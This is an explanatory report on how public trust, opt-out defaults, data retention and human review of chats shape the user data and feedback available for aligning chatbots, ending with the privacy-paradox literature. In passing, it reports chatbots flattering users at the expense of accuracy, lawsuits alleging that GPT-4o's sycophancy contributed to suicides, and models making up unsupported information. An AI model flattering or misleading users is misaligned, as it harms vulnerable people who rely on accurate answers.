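# How public trust shapes the data and feedback available for aligning AI systems

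## What alignment training takes from people

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by predicting what comes next. Companies train the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in two broad stages. During pre-training, the model acquires most of its knowledge from an enormous collection of text. Alignment training then shapes its behavior, including whether it follows instructions, acknowledges gaps in its knowledge, declines to help with crimes, or tells users what they want to hear.

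Much of the material for alignment training comes from people. Some are paid to judge answers, and others are ordinary users whose conversations and ratings the company keeps. Users can stay away from the chatbot, avoid certain subjects when using it, ignore the rating buttons, and often switch off the use of their data. Trust may affect each of these choices. Trust here means a person's expectation that a company or system will not use what they give it against their interests. Researchers know a fair amount about how worry and surveillance change what people do on search engines and other online services, but much less about how such changes affect a chatbot's training.

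### From a comparison to a change in behaviour

The best-known method of alignment training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's judgments of a model's answers. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) describes how Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3, an early model, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions better.

Ouyang's team first paid labelers to write good answers to a set of prompts, and trained the model to produce those answers. Labelers then ranked several of the model's own answers to the same prompt. The researchers used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict how highly the labelers would rate a given answer to a prompt, expressed as a number. In the last step, the language model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the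 language model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring answers more likely. Because this step doesn't require a human, a limited number of human judgments can steer a very large number of practice answers. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because a model trained only to raise its score tends to produce answers that score well but read badly.

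The reward model needs a rule that ties scores to choices. The usual one goes back to the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the reward scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being picked. A one-point lead gives A about a 73% chance, and a two-point lead about 88%. In training, the researchers know which answers people picked but not the scores, so they adjust the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If reviewers pick A over B three times in four, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 3, or roughly 1.1. Adding five points to every score would not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the gap between scores.

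Because the rule gives each answer a single score, it cannot separate a divided public from an unsure one. Suppose a quarter of the reviewers always choose B because they like short answers, and the rest always choose A. The fitted gap is 1.1, the same as if every reviewer leaned towards A but chose B one time in four. People who never compared the answers have no effect on the scores.

Some developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the chatbot straight from the comparisons, but as Türkoğlu notes, it still needs a preferred and a rejected answer for each training prompt. Records that pair a prompt with two such answers are called preference data. Google's *About preference tuning for Gemini models*, a guide for business customers who want to adapt a model themselves, specifies the same format.

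Modest amounts of such data can improve a model considerably. Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT models together took about 65 petaflop/s-days of computation, under 2% of the 3,640 used to pre-train GPT-3. There were about 40 labelers, who mostly spoke English, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they did not represent everyone who would use the models or be affected by them. InstructGPT made up unsupported information about half as often as GPT-3 in the tasks tested (21% against 41%), but showed no significant improvement on two tests of gender and social bias.

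InstructGPT dates from 2022, and developers now use other training signals alongside human judgment. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model with rules that automatically checked whether an answer was correct and in the right format. The model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. This method works where a program can check the answer, but DeepSeek's researchers named tasks without a reliable check as an open problem. Those tasks include much of what people want from a chatbot's conduct, such as replying tactfully to someone in distress.

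### Paid reviewers, ratings and conversation logs

Human data for alignment training comes from three supplies, and public trust bears on them unequally.

Paid reviewers are the source of feedback that a company controls most closely. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (a system card is the document that a developer publishes about a model's training and tests), Anthropic states that it engages workers through data work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI also pays for expertise, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes working with experienced professionals to create examples of real office and knowledge work. A company can decide how many reviewers to hire, what languages they speak and what instructions they follow, so public distrust hardly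 affects this source. Its weakness is that reviewers often judge answers to questions they did not ask.

Users who rate answers to their own questions inside the product know things a hired reviewer doesn't, including what they wanted and sometimes whether the advice worked. But a thumbs-up or thumbs-down is cruder than a comparison. Unless the product shows two answers side by side, the user rates only one, and the company has to convert that rating into something a reward model can use.

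Conversation logs are the stored record of what users typed and what the model replied. They supply examples of good and bad exchanges, realistic prompts for reviewers or other models to answer and judge, and material for tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes main safety benchmarks built from conversations representative of difficult cases in production data, chosen because existing models did not yet respond ideally to them. OpenAI's tests for users under 18 also draw on production examples, including ones about self-harm and eating disorders. If people stopped bringing such topics to ChatGPT, OpenAI would presumably lose both test cases and training text, and would find it harder to notice if the model handled those topics poorly.

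### What the developers publish about their sources

System cards give little detail on any of this. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic lists publicly available information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data (text generated by other models). The list does not include user chats, and a separate paragraph covers crowd workers. Fable 5.2 followed in November 2026, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who regularly reviews system cards, found no meaningful change in its training section (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

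OpenAI's description of its training data has become shorter. The card for GPT-5.6 still named information "that our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". The card for GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026, mentions only "diverse datasets", which OpenAI filters to reduce personal information. The change in wording is poor evidence of a change in practice, because two broader OpenAI documents name users and human trainers as sources. These are *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, which covers all of OpenAI's public systems in California, and the general account *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*. Google was more forthcoming about the generation before Gemini 4. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data, data from users of Google's products, and users' interactions with the model.

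The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training content on a standard form. These forms are the more useful source because they include direct questions about user data.

OpenAI ticked "No" for training on interactions with the model itself and "Yes" for interactions with its other services. It named ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, as products whose conversations it may use, subject to users' settings and opt-outs. A reader who saw only the first answer would wrongly conclude that OpenAI had ruled out using these conversations. Presumably it counts ChatGPT as a service rather than as the model. The company adds that the summary's statements on training data apply to later releases in the same model's lifecycle, which seems to include GPT-6.2 Astra.

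Anthropic answered yes to both questions in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5. It may train on chats and coding sessions if a user sends feedback, for instance with the thumbs buttons, or otherwise allows it. It may also use data from its employees' use of internal model versions. An outsider cannot tell whether Opus 5 and Fable differ in their sources or only the two documents differ. Google confirms in its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) that it trains on user chats with its Gemini apps.

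None of the three summaries gives the number of conversations used, the fraction of preference data that came from users rather than paid reviewers, or the weight either received. The *Google Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models gives Google a score of zero for disclosing how it acquires data, after the company answered that it used "most of these industry methods". The missing figures limit every later estimate. Even if we knew exactly how many people distrust a chatbot, we could not tell how much alignment data the company loses, because nobody outside it knows how much of that data depends on those people.

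### Four decisions in the hands of the user

People who choose not to use an AI system leave no conversation logs or ratings. Trust differs between groups, so the people who stay away may not resemble those who use it.

Users then decide how much to disclose, meaning how much personal or sensitive information to give. A woman who asks about her own symptom "for a friend", or a man who mentions a debt but not that it came from gambling, still produces a log, but a less accurate one. This loss is the hardest to detect, because a company can count accounts, opt-outs and clicks but has no record of what people chose not to type.

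Whether users allow training on their conversations is a separate matter that depends largely on the default setting. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) describes a study in which Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford compared the privacy policies of six US companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). All six used chats for training by default, and not all let users opt out. Under an opt-out default, a user who does nothing gives permission, perhaps out of trust or perhaps because they never found the setting.

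Finally, users decide whether to rate an answer. A user who doesn't rate withholds a judgment but may leave the chat log available. At Anthropic, clicking thumbs up or down can itself release the chat for training. A wary user who knows this has a reason not to click, even when they have a useful opinion of the answer.

Distrust is only one possible cause of each refusal. People also avoid chatbots because they have no use for them, write short prompts because they are in a hurry, and ignore a chatbot's rating buttons just as they ignore most others. Low usage, short prompts and missing ratings therefore do not measure distrust. To attribute missing data to distrust, a researcher has to show that the behaviour changes when trust changes and other factors stay the same.

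### Trust, worry and opinions about AI

Trust in a company's handling of data is easy to confuse with stated concern about privacy and with confidence in a chatbot's answers. Stated concern is how worried people say they are when asked. Someone can report strong concern about privacy in general and still regard one particular company as safe, or report none because the subject has never come up. Similarly, plenty of people might rely on a chatbot's recipe or tax advice while assuming that its owner will exploit whatever they type.

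General attitudes to AI are even less closely related to the subject. A pollster might ask whether AI is developing too fast, or how worried people are that it could one day threaten human survival.

The answers concern the speed of the technology and its distant dangers, not how much data the public will withhold. A software developer who fears for human survival may still paste code into a chatbot all day, and an AI enthusiast may never mention a diagnosis to one. A poll of all adults also includes people who have no conversations to share, and respondents give up nothing by sounding worried. A more relevant poll would ask users of a named chatbot whether they had changed its training setting and what they would refuse to tell it. Those answers would still be self-reports, which might not match the company's logs.

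## Which conversations a company may train on

A chat can enter a company's training data only if the company trains on that type of account, the user's settings allow it, and the company keeps the text long enough to use it. Software then removes names and other identifiers, and a contractor may read what remains. Users have some control over this process, but in most cases it continues unless they act to stop it.

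### Personal and business accounts

Developers train mostly on conversations from individual accounts. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, the company does not by default train on text from ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu or healthcare workspaces. It also leaves out text sent through its API, the interface that lets other companies' software call a model. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) likewise exempts Claude for Work, the government and education versions of Claude, and API use. xAI (2025), the developer of the chatbot Grok, also says it doesn't train on business customers' content.

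Organizations can choose to share more data. OpenAI's API customers can opt in by sending feedback from the Playground, a web page for trying out models. They can also share the data they use to test or adapt a model, but only if an account owner turns that option on.

The logs therefore give a lopsided picture of how people use chatbots. A company normally can't train on a contract that a lawyer drafts on her firm's account, but it can train on her questions about her own divorce if she asks them on a free account and hasn't opted out. The logs do include some work, since plenty of people do their jobs on personal accounts, but probably not the most carefully guarded work. This may be one reason OpenAI pays professionals to write examples of office tasks, although it doesn't give that reason.

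A promise not to train on business data is also different from a promise not to store it. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) describes two cases. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, it began keeping their user data for 30 days to support its safety work, even though several business customers had agreements that it would retain nothing. And a security researcher found that Grok Build, a coding assistant, was copying customers' entire code collections to a storage site controlled by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). In one test it uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes. SpaceXAI replied that it never retained code from customers with zero-retention agreements, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, promised to delete everything users had uploaded. Neither case is evidence that a company trained on the data, but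 customers who hear about them have less reason to rely on a promise not to train on their data.

### What the default settings allow

OpenAI trains on conversations from personal accounts (Free, Plus and Pro) by default. Users can turn off the setting, called "Improve the model for everyone", without losing their chat history. OpenAI also doesn't train on temporary chats unless the user later saves them to their history.

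Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, the Keep Activity setting both saves a user's chats and lets Google train on them. If the user turns it off, future chats no longer appear in their history, and Gemini loses its connection to some other apps, including Google Workspace. Someone might leave the setting on because they want to find last week's recipe, so leaving it on is weak evidence that they trust Google. Users can keep a single conversation out of training without changing the setting by using a temporary chat. Christakis (2026) compared the policies and interfaces of five chatbots in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* and recommended that companies let people keep their full history with training switched off.

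Google says that Gemini's settings, including Keep Activity, do not control its processing of chats to create anonymized data for improving its services.

Until 2025 Anthropic, unlike the other large developers, trained on consumer chats only if the user had explicitly agreed or had reported the material to the company. In August of that year it announced that it would use chats and coding sessions from Free, Pro and Max accounts if users allowed it. Existing users saw a pop-up window and had until October 8 to decide. After that date they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. New users choose when they sign up.

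Anthropic presented this as giving users a choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because Anthropic could now use the text unless the user disabled the setting. Stanford University (2025) gave a similar account. Both descriptions have some merit. Every existing Claude user had to get past a screen that mentioned training, whereas a ChatGPT user may never come across the setting. But the switch in Anthropic's pop-up was already on, so anyone who clicked "Accept" without reading agreed to training.

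Grok's developer has since changed its name again, to SpaceXSI. Under its *Terms of Service*, dated October 2026, people who log in can choose whether the company trains on their content. People who use Grok without logging in grant the company full rights to train on whatever they type, where the law permits. According to xAI's earlier user guidance, logged-out users in some regions outside the EU and UK cannot opt out. A cautious person who avoids creating an account may therefore have less control than someone who creates one.

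DeepSeek says in its February 2026 privacy policy that it uses what people type to train its models, among other purposes, and that it stores the data in China. *Does DeepSeek Train on API Data?*, a post by cncsmonster on a personal website, quotes a clause in DeepSeek's terms that lets users opt out of training. The opt-out setting has the same name as OpenAI's.

Meta seems to offer the least choice. Like the other companies in the study by King, Klyman and colleagues, it appears to train on users' chats by default. According to *Your Data Are Training AI, and Silence Counted as Yes*, by the newsletter writer theslowai, Meta has no setting to turn training off; people in the UK and EU can file a form objecting to the use of their data, but people in the United States effectively cannot opt out. These claims are mainly about posts on Meta's social networks, so they are weaker evidence about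 conversations with its chatbot.

### How long chats last, and what a rating changes

The companies with the most detailed published rules differ more in how long they keep chats than in what they do when someone who has turned training off rates an answer.

| Developer | How long it keeps ordinary chats | If a user rates an answer with training off |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | It may train on the entire conversation |
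| Anthropic | Up to 5 years for training if the user allows it; otherwise 30 days | It stores the entire conversation for up to 5 years and may train on it |
| Google | 18 months unless the user changes this; 72 hours with Keep Activity off | It may use the feedback and the last 24 hours of chats |
| xAI | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | It may train on the feedback |

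OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that if a user who has opted out of training clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may train on "the entire conversation associated with that feedback". Suppose a woman spends an hour discussing her marriage and then gives a thumbs-up to a suggested book title. She probably thinks she has only rated the title, but she has also given OpenAI permission to train on what she said about her marriage.

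The material Google collects with feedback can include the user's other chats from the past day, uploaded files, and content from connected apps. Anthropic says it does not combine feedback with a user's other conversations.

Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, call this practice deceptive because a small gesture overrides a setting the user chose deliberately. They add that choosing between two answers shown side by side can have the same effect. Some of their details are now out of date. For example, they say Anthropic retains feedback for ten years, but the company currently gives a period of five years. Christakis recommends that companies make the opt-out "feedback-proof", so that a click cannot silently cancel it.

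The rule lets companies train on only those conversations that opted-out users chose to rate, so these users are not entirely missing from the data. Wary users might rate more often if a company collected only the rating, not the conversation. But a reward model can learn little from a thumbs-down without the prompt and answer it refers to, so the company would need to keep at least that exchange.

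Users can also change their minds later. OpenAI says it will not train on new conversations after a user opts out, and Anthropic also excludes the user's earlier chats from future training. However, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the data stay in training runs already under way and in models already trained, so opting out after losing trust in Anthropic affects only later training runs.

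A company may still train on some safety-related chats after a user opts out. Anthropic may use chats that its systems flag for safety review to train the models its Safeguards team uses to detect misuse, whatever the user's setting. It can keep flagged text for up to two years and the associated safety scores for up to seven. OpenAI has a narrower exception for Daybreak, a program that gives approved people access to its models for sensitive cybersecurity work. OpenAI may use content from those sessions to improve its models even when the person's ordinary training setting is off. When distrust leads people to opt out, companies therefore probably lose less of the data for detecting misuse than of the data for teaching a chatbot to answer ordinary people well.

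### Removing names and reading what is left

Companies usually try to separate a chat from the person who wrote it before using it. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. Anthropic uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data and unlinks feedback from the user's ID.

Disconnecting a conversation from the user's account is easier than making its text anonymous. The text may identify the writer, for instance if they mention a rare illness, a small town and their boss's name. Removing such details can also make the conversation less useful for training. A good answer to a medical question may depend on the patient's age or where they live, and a reviewer who can't see those facts may misjudge the reply.

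In September 2026, the news site 404 Media published *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), a report on leaked OpenAI documents and real users' prompts. Under the internal name Project Lily, OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT conversations and rate and critique the chatbot's replies. The contractors read some conversations in full, including sensitive personal information.

The contractors did not see usernames. But *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that above the prompt they could see a summary of the user's "memories", the facts ChatGPT had stored from earlier chats. The summary sometimes revealed what the person had used ChatGPT for and where in the world they might live. So a contractor reviewing one chat about a cover letter might also learn something about the user's other conversations. OpenAI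 presumably includes the summary because ChatGPT uses memories to write its answers, and a reviewer who couldn't see them could not tell why ChatGPT replied as it did.

OpenAI says that a model called Privacy Filter removes personal information before the contractors see a chat. In the filter's documentation, OpenAI warns that the model can make mistakes, miss uncommon kinds of identifier, and remove too little when it has little context. The company also acknowledged to 404 Media that sensitive details can still get through.

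The project had an alignment purpose. According to the internal documents, the contractors were training ChatGPT not to present itself as human and to be less sycophantic, that is, less likely to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy. Sycophancy had become a serious problem for OpenAI, and several lawsuits allege that its overly agreeable GPT-4o model contributed to users' suicides.

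Real conversations are well suited to this work because sycophancy often builds up over many messages, as a user describes a grievance and the chatbot gradually takes their side. A hired reviewer who invents a one-line prompt will seldom reproduce that. A contractor can also give a low rating to a comforting reply that the user liked. If the ratings feed a reward model, training would make such replies less likely. Cox did not report how much ChatGPT changed as a result.

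Project Lily also shows that distrust can affect paid feedback. However many contractors OpenAI hires, this kind of review requires conversations for them to read. OpenAI says that its staff and contractors will not read a user's chats to improve its models if the user has opted out, though they may still do so to investigate abuse, provide support or deal with legal matters. If people who confide in ChatGPT about their mental health opted out more often than others, the contractors would see fewer of the conversations in which a flattering answer can do the most harm.

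Someone who worked with the prompts told Cox that they didn't think ChatGPT users knew humans were reading their chats. When 404 Media asked OpenAI where it had told users this, the company didn't answer, but it pointed to a help page after the story came out. Anthropic confirmed that it also has humans review chats from users who have turned on the training setting, and said it removes account identifiers first.

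OpenAI discloses the practice on its current help page, where it asks users not to enter sensitive information they wouldn't want anyone to review or use. Few people are likely to read that page before typing. The providers of all five chatbots that Christakis examined in February 2026 reserved the right to have people read conversations, but only Gemini's interface warned users of this. Google is also fairly open about what its reviewers do. They judge whether Gemini's answers are poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes them.

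In Europe, companies may have a legal duty to be more open. Constantin cites the EU Court of Justice's 2025 ruling in *EDPS v SRB*, which held that an organization must tell people who will receive their data when it collects the data, whether or not the recipient could identify them. On Constantin's reading, the fact that OpenAI's contractors see no usernames doesn't excuse the company from this duty.

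Clearer warnings might lead to fewer candid conversations, which would be bad for training. But people who first learn from a newspaper that humans read their conversations may feel deceived, and withdraw more than they would have if the company had told them at the start. It is unclear which approach would lose a company more data in the long run.

### When a court kept the deleted chats

A court can prevent a company from honouring its own deletion policy. In May 2025 a US federal court hearing the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had deleted themselves. The newspaper was concerned that people might be using ChatGPT to reproduce its articles and then deleting the evidence, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI's big privacy problem*. OpenAI's chief executive,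 Sam Altman, called the demand inappropriate and proposed an "AI privilege" that would protect chats as the law protects what patients tell their doctors.

The order covered free and paid consumer accounts but not ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu, or API customers with zero-retention agreements, so it most affected the people with the least bargaining power. Mireshghallah and Li concluded at the time that consumers could not really delete their ChatGPT data.

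OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on September 26, 2025, after about four months, and in October Magistrate Judge Ona Wang approved the parties' agreement to lift the order. OpenAI went back to deleting chats within 30 days, but it had to keep those it had already preserved and continue saving data from accounts that the newspaper had flagged. In a separate dispute in the same litigation, the court ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million chat logs with identifying details removed. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld that decision in January 2026.

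The order concerned evidence and did not put deleted chats into OpenAI's training data. OpenAI said it stored the preserved material separately, where only a small legal and security team could access it. The order matters here because no company can promise how a court will treat what people type. A user who had confessed something painful, relying on being able to delete it, had good reason to be more careful afterwards, even if they thought OpenAI had behaved properly.

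### How far defaults decide who takes part

There appears to be no public figure for how many people turn off training in any major chatbot. One of the closer substitutes is the count of privacy requests that SpaceXSI publishes each year, as California law requires, though this doesn't include a number for training opt-outs. For 2025, the company reports 229,589 downloads of account data by US users and 65 requests from Californians asking its privacy team to delete data. The deletion count is a misleading measure of concern, because Grok users can delete their chats in the app without contacting the privacy team.

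An opt-out rate would be hard to interpret as a measure of trust because it depends on the default setting. In a hypothetical group of 100 users, 70 never touch the setting, 20 choose to refuse, and 10 choose to agree. If training is on by default, 80 people take part. If it is off by default, 10 do. Participation is eight times higher in the first case, even though the users' level of trust is the same.

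Anthropic has used both kinds of policy for the same product, so it could provide some real figures, but it has not published the share of users who allowed training before or after it changed its policy in 2025. For now, the best evidence comes from other services, where the stakes and the wording of the choice are different.

Online advertising shows what can happen when people have to find the opt-out themselves. For years American internet users could opt out of targeted ads by clicking a small icon called AdChoices. *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising*, a 2020 study by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Shaoyin Du, found that only 0.23% of ad impressions in the United States went to people who had done so. Surveys at the time regularly found that many more people disliked the tracking. The opt-out was obscure and somewhat awkward to use, so its low uptake is poor evidence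 that everyone else was content.

Apple did something closer to the opposite. From April 2021, an iPhone app had to ask permission, in a pop-up with two plain options, before tracking its user across other companies' apps and websites. Most people said no. The analytics company Flurry estimated in the first weeks that about 12% of users worldwide, and 4% in the United States, allowed tracking. AppsFlyer, a company that measures advertising, later reported about 46% among people who were shown the prompt. The estimates differ because the two companies counted different apps and users.

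Apple's numbers can't be applied directly to chatbots. Tracking for ads offers most people no obvious benefit, whereas a chatbot user may like helping to improve a tool they use every day. But a chat can also reveal much more than a list of apps. Still, the Apple case makes it hard to treat a user's failure to opt out as informed agreement.

A third kind of evidence concerns who remains in a dataset after some people leave it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, required many websites to obtain consent before tracking visitors. In *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (2023), Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz used records from a company that provided tracking technology to much of the online travel industry to compare sites that the regulation affected with similar sites that it did not. The number of consumers the company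 could observe fell by about 12.5%, but it could track the remaining consumers for longer.

The researchers' explanation is that some people had already been protecting their privacy by deleting their cookies, the small files that let a site recognize a returning browser. Each time they did, they looked like a new customer with a very short history. Once they could refuse tracking, these false customers disappeared from the records. The remaining data were cleaner, and the average consumer in them was worth more to advertisers.

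Something similar could happen with chatbots. People who now opt out of training may previously have deleted their chats or disguised the details, so a company might lose less useful data than the number of lost accounts suggests. But the comparison is limited, because an advertiser only needs to predict what its remaining customers will buy, while a chatbot also has to behave well towards people who opted out.

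Opt-out rates can also jump when a setting makes the news. In May 2021 the National Health Service in England announced a plan to collect patients' records from general practitioners in a central database for research and planning. It would include patients by default, giving them only a few weeks to object before collection began. Doctors' groups and privacy campaigners protested, and more than a million people opted out in June alone. The government postponed the start from July to September, then indefinitely.

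Still, only around 5% of patients in England had a national opt-out in the years that followed. The option had existed since 2018, so the surge in June 2021 came from people learning about it and having a deadline. A low opt-out rate at a chatbot company could likewise rise within weeks if enough users heard about the setting at the same time from someone other than the company.

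## Whether stated privacy concern predicts what people share

Without opt-out figures from the chatbot companies, outsiders often rely on surveys of stated privacy concern to estimate how much distrust reduces data sharing. These surveys would be a good substitute if worried people reliably shared less. Researchers have argued for more than twenty years about whether they do, mostly using evidence from shops, payment apps and social networks.

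The privacy paradox is the finding that people who say they care about privacy often share data as freely as others. Barry Brown, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, used the phrase in 2001 for internet users who voiced concern about privacy but gave it up for small rewards such as supermarket loyalty points. Acquisti and Grossklags (2003) proposed an experiment on why people's attitudes to information security differ from their behaviour. A review by Kokolakis (2015), *Privacy attitudes and privacy behaviour*, cites an estimate that internet users value their browsing history at about €7, the price of a Big Mac meal.

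Someone may care a good deal about privacy and still sell a list of websites cheaply because they expect no harm from it, so a low price doesn't prove that people are inconsistent. To find a contradiction, researchers have to compare what people say with what the same people do, and they have made two different comparisons under the same name. Some test whether people share more than they said they would, and others test whether worried people share as much as unworried people. The results can differ because if everyone shared twice as much as they said they would, a survey would badly underestimate how much people share but would still show who shares least.

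### Broken promises and free pizza

In *The Privacy Paradox* (2007), Patricia Norberg, Daniel Horne and David Horne asked small groups of students how willing they would be to give a company various personal details. Weeks later, someone presented as a market researcher asked the same students for those details, and the students gave considerably more than they had said they would.

The researchers suspected that perceived risk affects what people intend to disclose, while trust affects what they actually disclose. Their results supported the hypothesis about risk but not the one about trust. With so few students, though, they could easily have missed a modest effect of trust.

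*The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study of 3,108 undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who signed up for a 2014 project offering them $100 each in bitcoin. (Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker published a first version in 2017.) The students said how much they wanted to keep their transactions private from the government, the wallet provider and the public, then chose a digital wallet from a list in random order. The order affected which wallet they chose, often against their stated preferences, and giving them more information about the wallets' privacy features did little to change this.

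In the best-known part of the experiment, the researchers asked students for their friends' email addresses and offered a randomly chosen group a free pizza in return. Students could protect their friends by entering false addresses, but far fewer did so when offered pizza. Students who had said they strongly preferred privacy behaved much like the others.

According to the World Economic Forum's *Would you give up your friend's privacy for pizza?* (2017), an overwhelming majority of students chose the pizza. That overstates the pizza's effect. Most students gave their friends' real addresses even when offered nothing, so the pizza changed the behaviour of only a minority. The students were also giving away someone else's privacy, to researchers at MIT, their own university, and many probably saw little harm in it. A student who would give MIT a friend's address might still refuse to give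 an unfamiliar company their own medical history.

Athey and colleagues found that reassuring but irrelevant information also made MIT students more willing to give up private data. If reassurance can increase sharing without adding any protection, a rise in sharing is weak evidence that a company has become more trustworthy.

### Real permissions on Alipay

Alipay, a Chinese payment app with more than 900 million users, offers a more realistic test. It contains over two million "mini-programs", small apps from other companies for things like renting a bicycle or ordering food. A mini-program requests personal data on a user's first visit, which can be just a nickname or can include a national ID number or credit score. A user who refuses can't use it.

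Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Data Privacy and Digital Demand*, surveyed Alipay users in July 2020 and matched their answers to the company's records. Their main sample was 10,875 people who had used mini-programs. Of these, 46% said they were very concerned about possible harm from sharing data with mini-programs, 39% were concerned and 15% were not concerned. The table shows, for each group, the average number of mini-programs people visited for the first time and the average number of these they gave data to. The refusal rates are calculated from those averages.

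| Answer to the survey | Year before: visited | Year before: agreed | Year before: refused | 17 months after: visited | 17 months after: agreed | 17 months after: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not concerned | 14.3 | 11.2 | 22% | 27.8 | 22.5 | 19% |
| Concerned | 15.5 | 11.5 | 26% | 32.8 | 24.6 | 25% |
| Very concerned | 16.3 | 11.3 | 31% | 33.4 | 23.8 | 29% |

("Year before" is the 13 months up to and including the survey.)

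The privacy paradox is clear when sharing is measured by permissions granted. Very concerned users gave their data to as many mini-programs as unconcerned users before the survey, and to slightly more afterwards. But they also refused requests more often, turning down 29% in the later period, compared with 19% for unconcerned users. They still shared as much because they tried more mini-programs.

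Both descriptions are correct, but they suit different purposes. A company estimating how much data it will receive needs the number of permissions, while a researcher studying whether concern makes people more careful should look at the refusal rate. That rate isn't a pure measure of caution, since some people presumably left because the mini-program wasn't what they were looking for.

The evidence that worried users shared *more* is weaker than the evidence that they didn't share less. The first version of *The Data Privacy Paradox and Digital Demand* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2021) reported no relationship between concern and the number of permissions. The 2022 version adds the months after the survey, when the worried groups came to share more than the unconcerned group. But once the researchers allowed for age, gender, city and experience with Alipay, the difference between very concerned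 and unconcerned users in those months was no longer statistically significant.

The sample is also unusual. Alipay sent the survey to 2.5 million active users, and 14,250 finished it, fewer than six in a thousand. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these people used the app more than most. Two of the four researchers worked at the Luohan Academy, a research institute founded by Alibaba, which is closely tied to Alipay. That connection gave them unusually good data but also a reason to welcome the finding that worried customers keep sharing.

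### What the pooled surveys show

Most studies of the paradox are surveys that ask people how worried they are and how much they share. Researchers summarize the relationship with a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. A correlation of −1 would mean that sharing falls in a perfect straight line as concern rises, and 0 would mean that the two have no straight-line relationship.

*Online privacy concerns and privacy management* (Baruh, Secinti and Cemalcilar, 2017) combined 166 studies with 75,269 participants in 34 countries. People who were more concerned about privacy were no less likely to use social networks, but they used other online services less, shared less information and did more to protect themselves. Across the 37 studies that measured sharing, the correlation between concern and sharing was −0.13 (95% confidence interval −0.18 to −0.07).

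Stated privacy concern is only weakly related to how much people share. If both followed a bell curve, about 46% of people with above-average concern would be above-average sharers, compared with 54% of people with below-average concern. Using a survey of concern to identify low sharers would therefore work only slightly better than chance.

Yu and colleagues (2020) reached a different conclusion in *A meta-analysis to explore privacy cognition and information disclosure of internet users*, which covered 104 studies with 42,256 participants. They reported that privacy concern reduced people's intention to disclose information but had no significant effect on actual disclosure, and they took this as confirmation of the privacy paradox.

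Dienlin and Sun (2021), in *Does the privacy paradox exist?*, found serious errors in that analysis. Yu's team had compared two statistical models, one with a direct link from concern to disclosure and one without, and reported that adding the link made the model fit the data much worse. But the added link gave the model every possible connection between its variables, which guarantees a perfect fit, and Dienlin and Sun got a perfect fit when they reran it.

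They also objected that the evidence Yu and colleagues chose left out an indirect route, in which concern may reduce disclosure by first reducing the intention to disclose. The simple correlation between concern and disclosure, which includes both the direct and indirect routes, was −0.063 and statistically significant. The correlation between perceived risk (how dangerous people thought it was to share information) and disclosure was −0.165.

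Dienlin and Sun then asked whether these effects were large enough to matter, treating any correlation between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible. The whole confidence interval from Baruh and colleagues lies outside that range, so it counts against the privacy paradox. The interval from Yu's data runs from −0.12 to about −0.01, so the true effect could be small or negligible. A different cutoff would change these conclusions. A correlation of −0.06 might interest a psychologist but be too weak to help a company plan its data supply.

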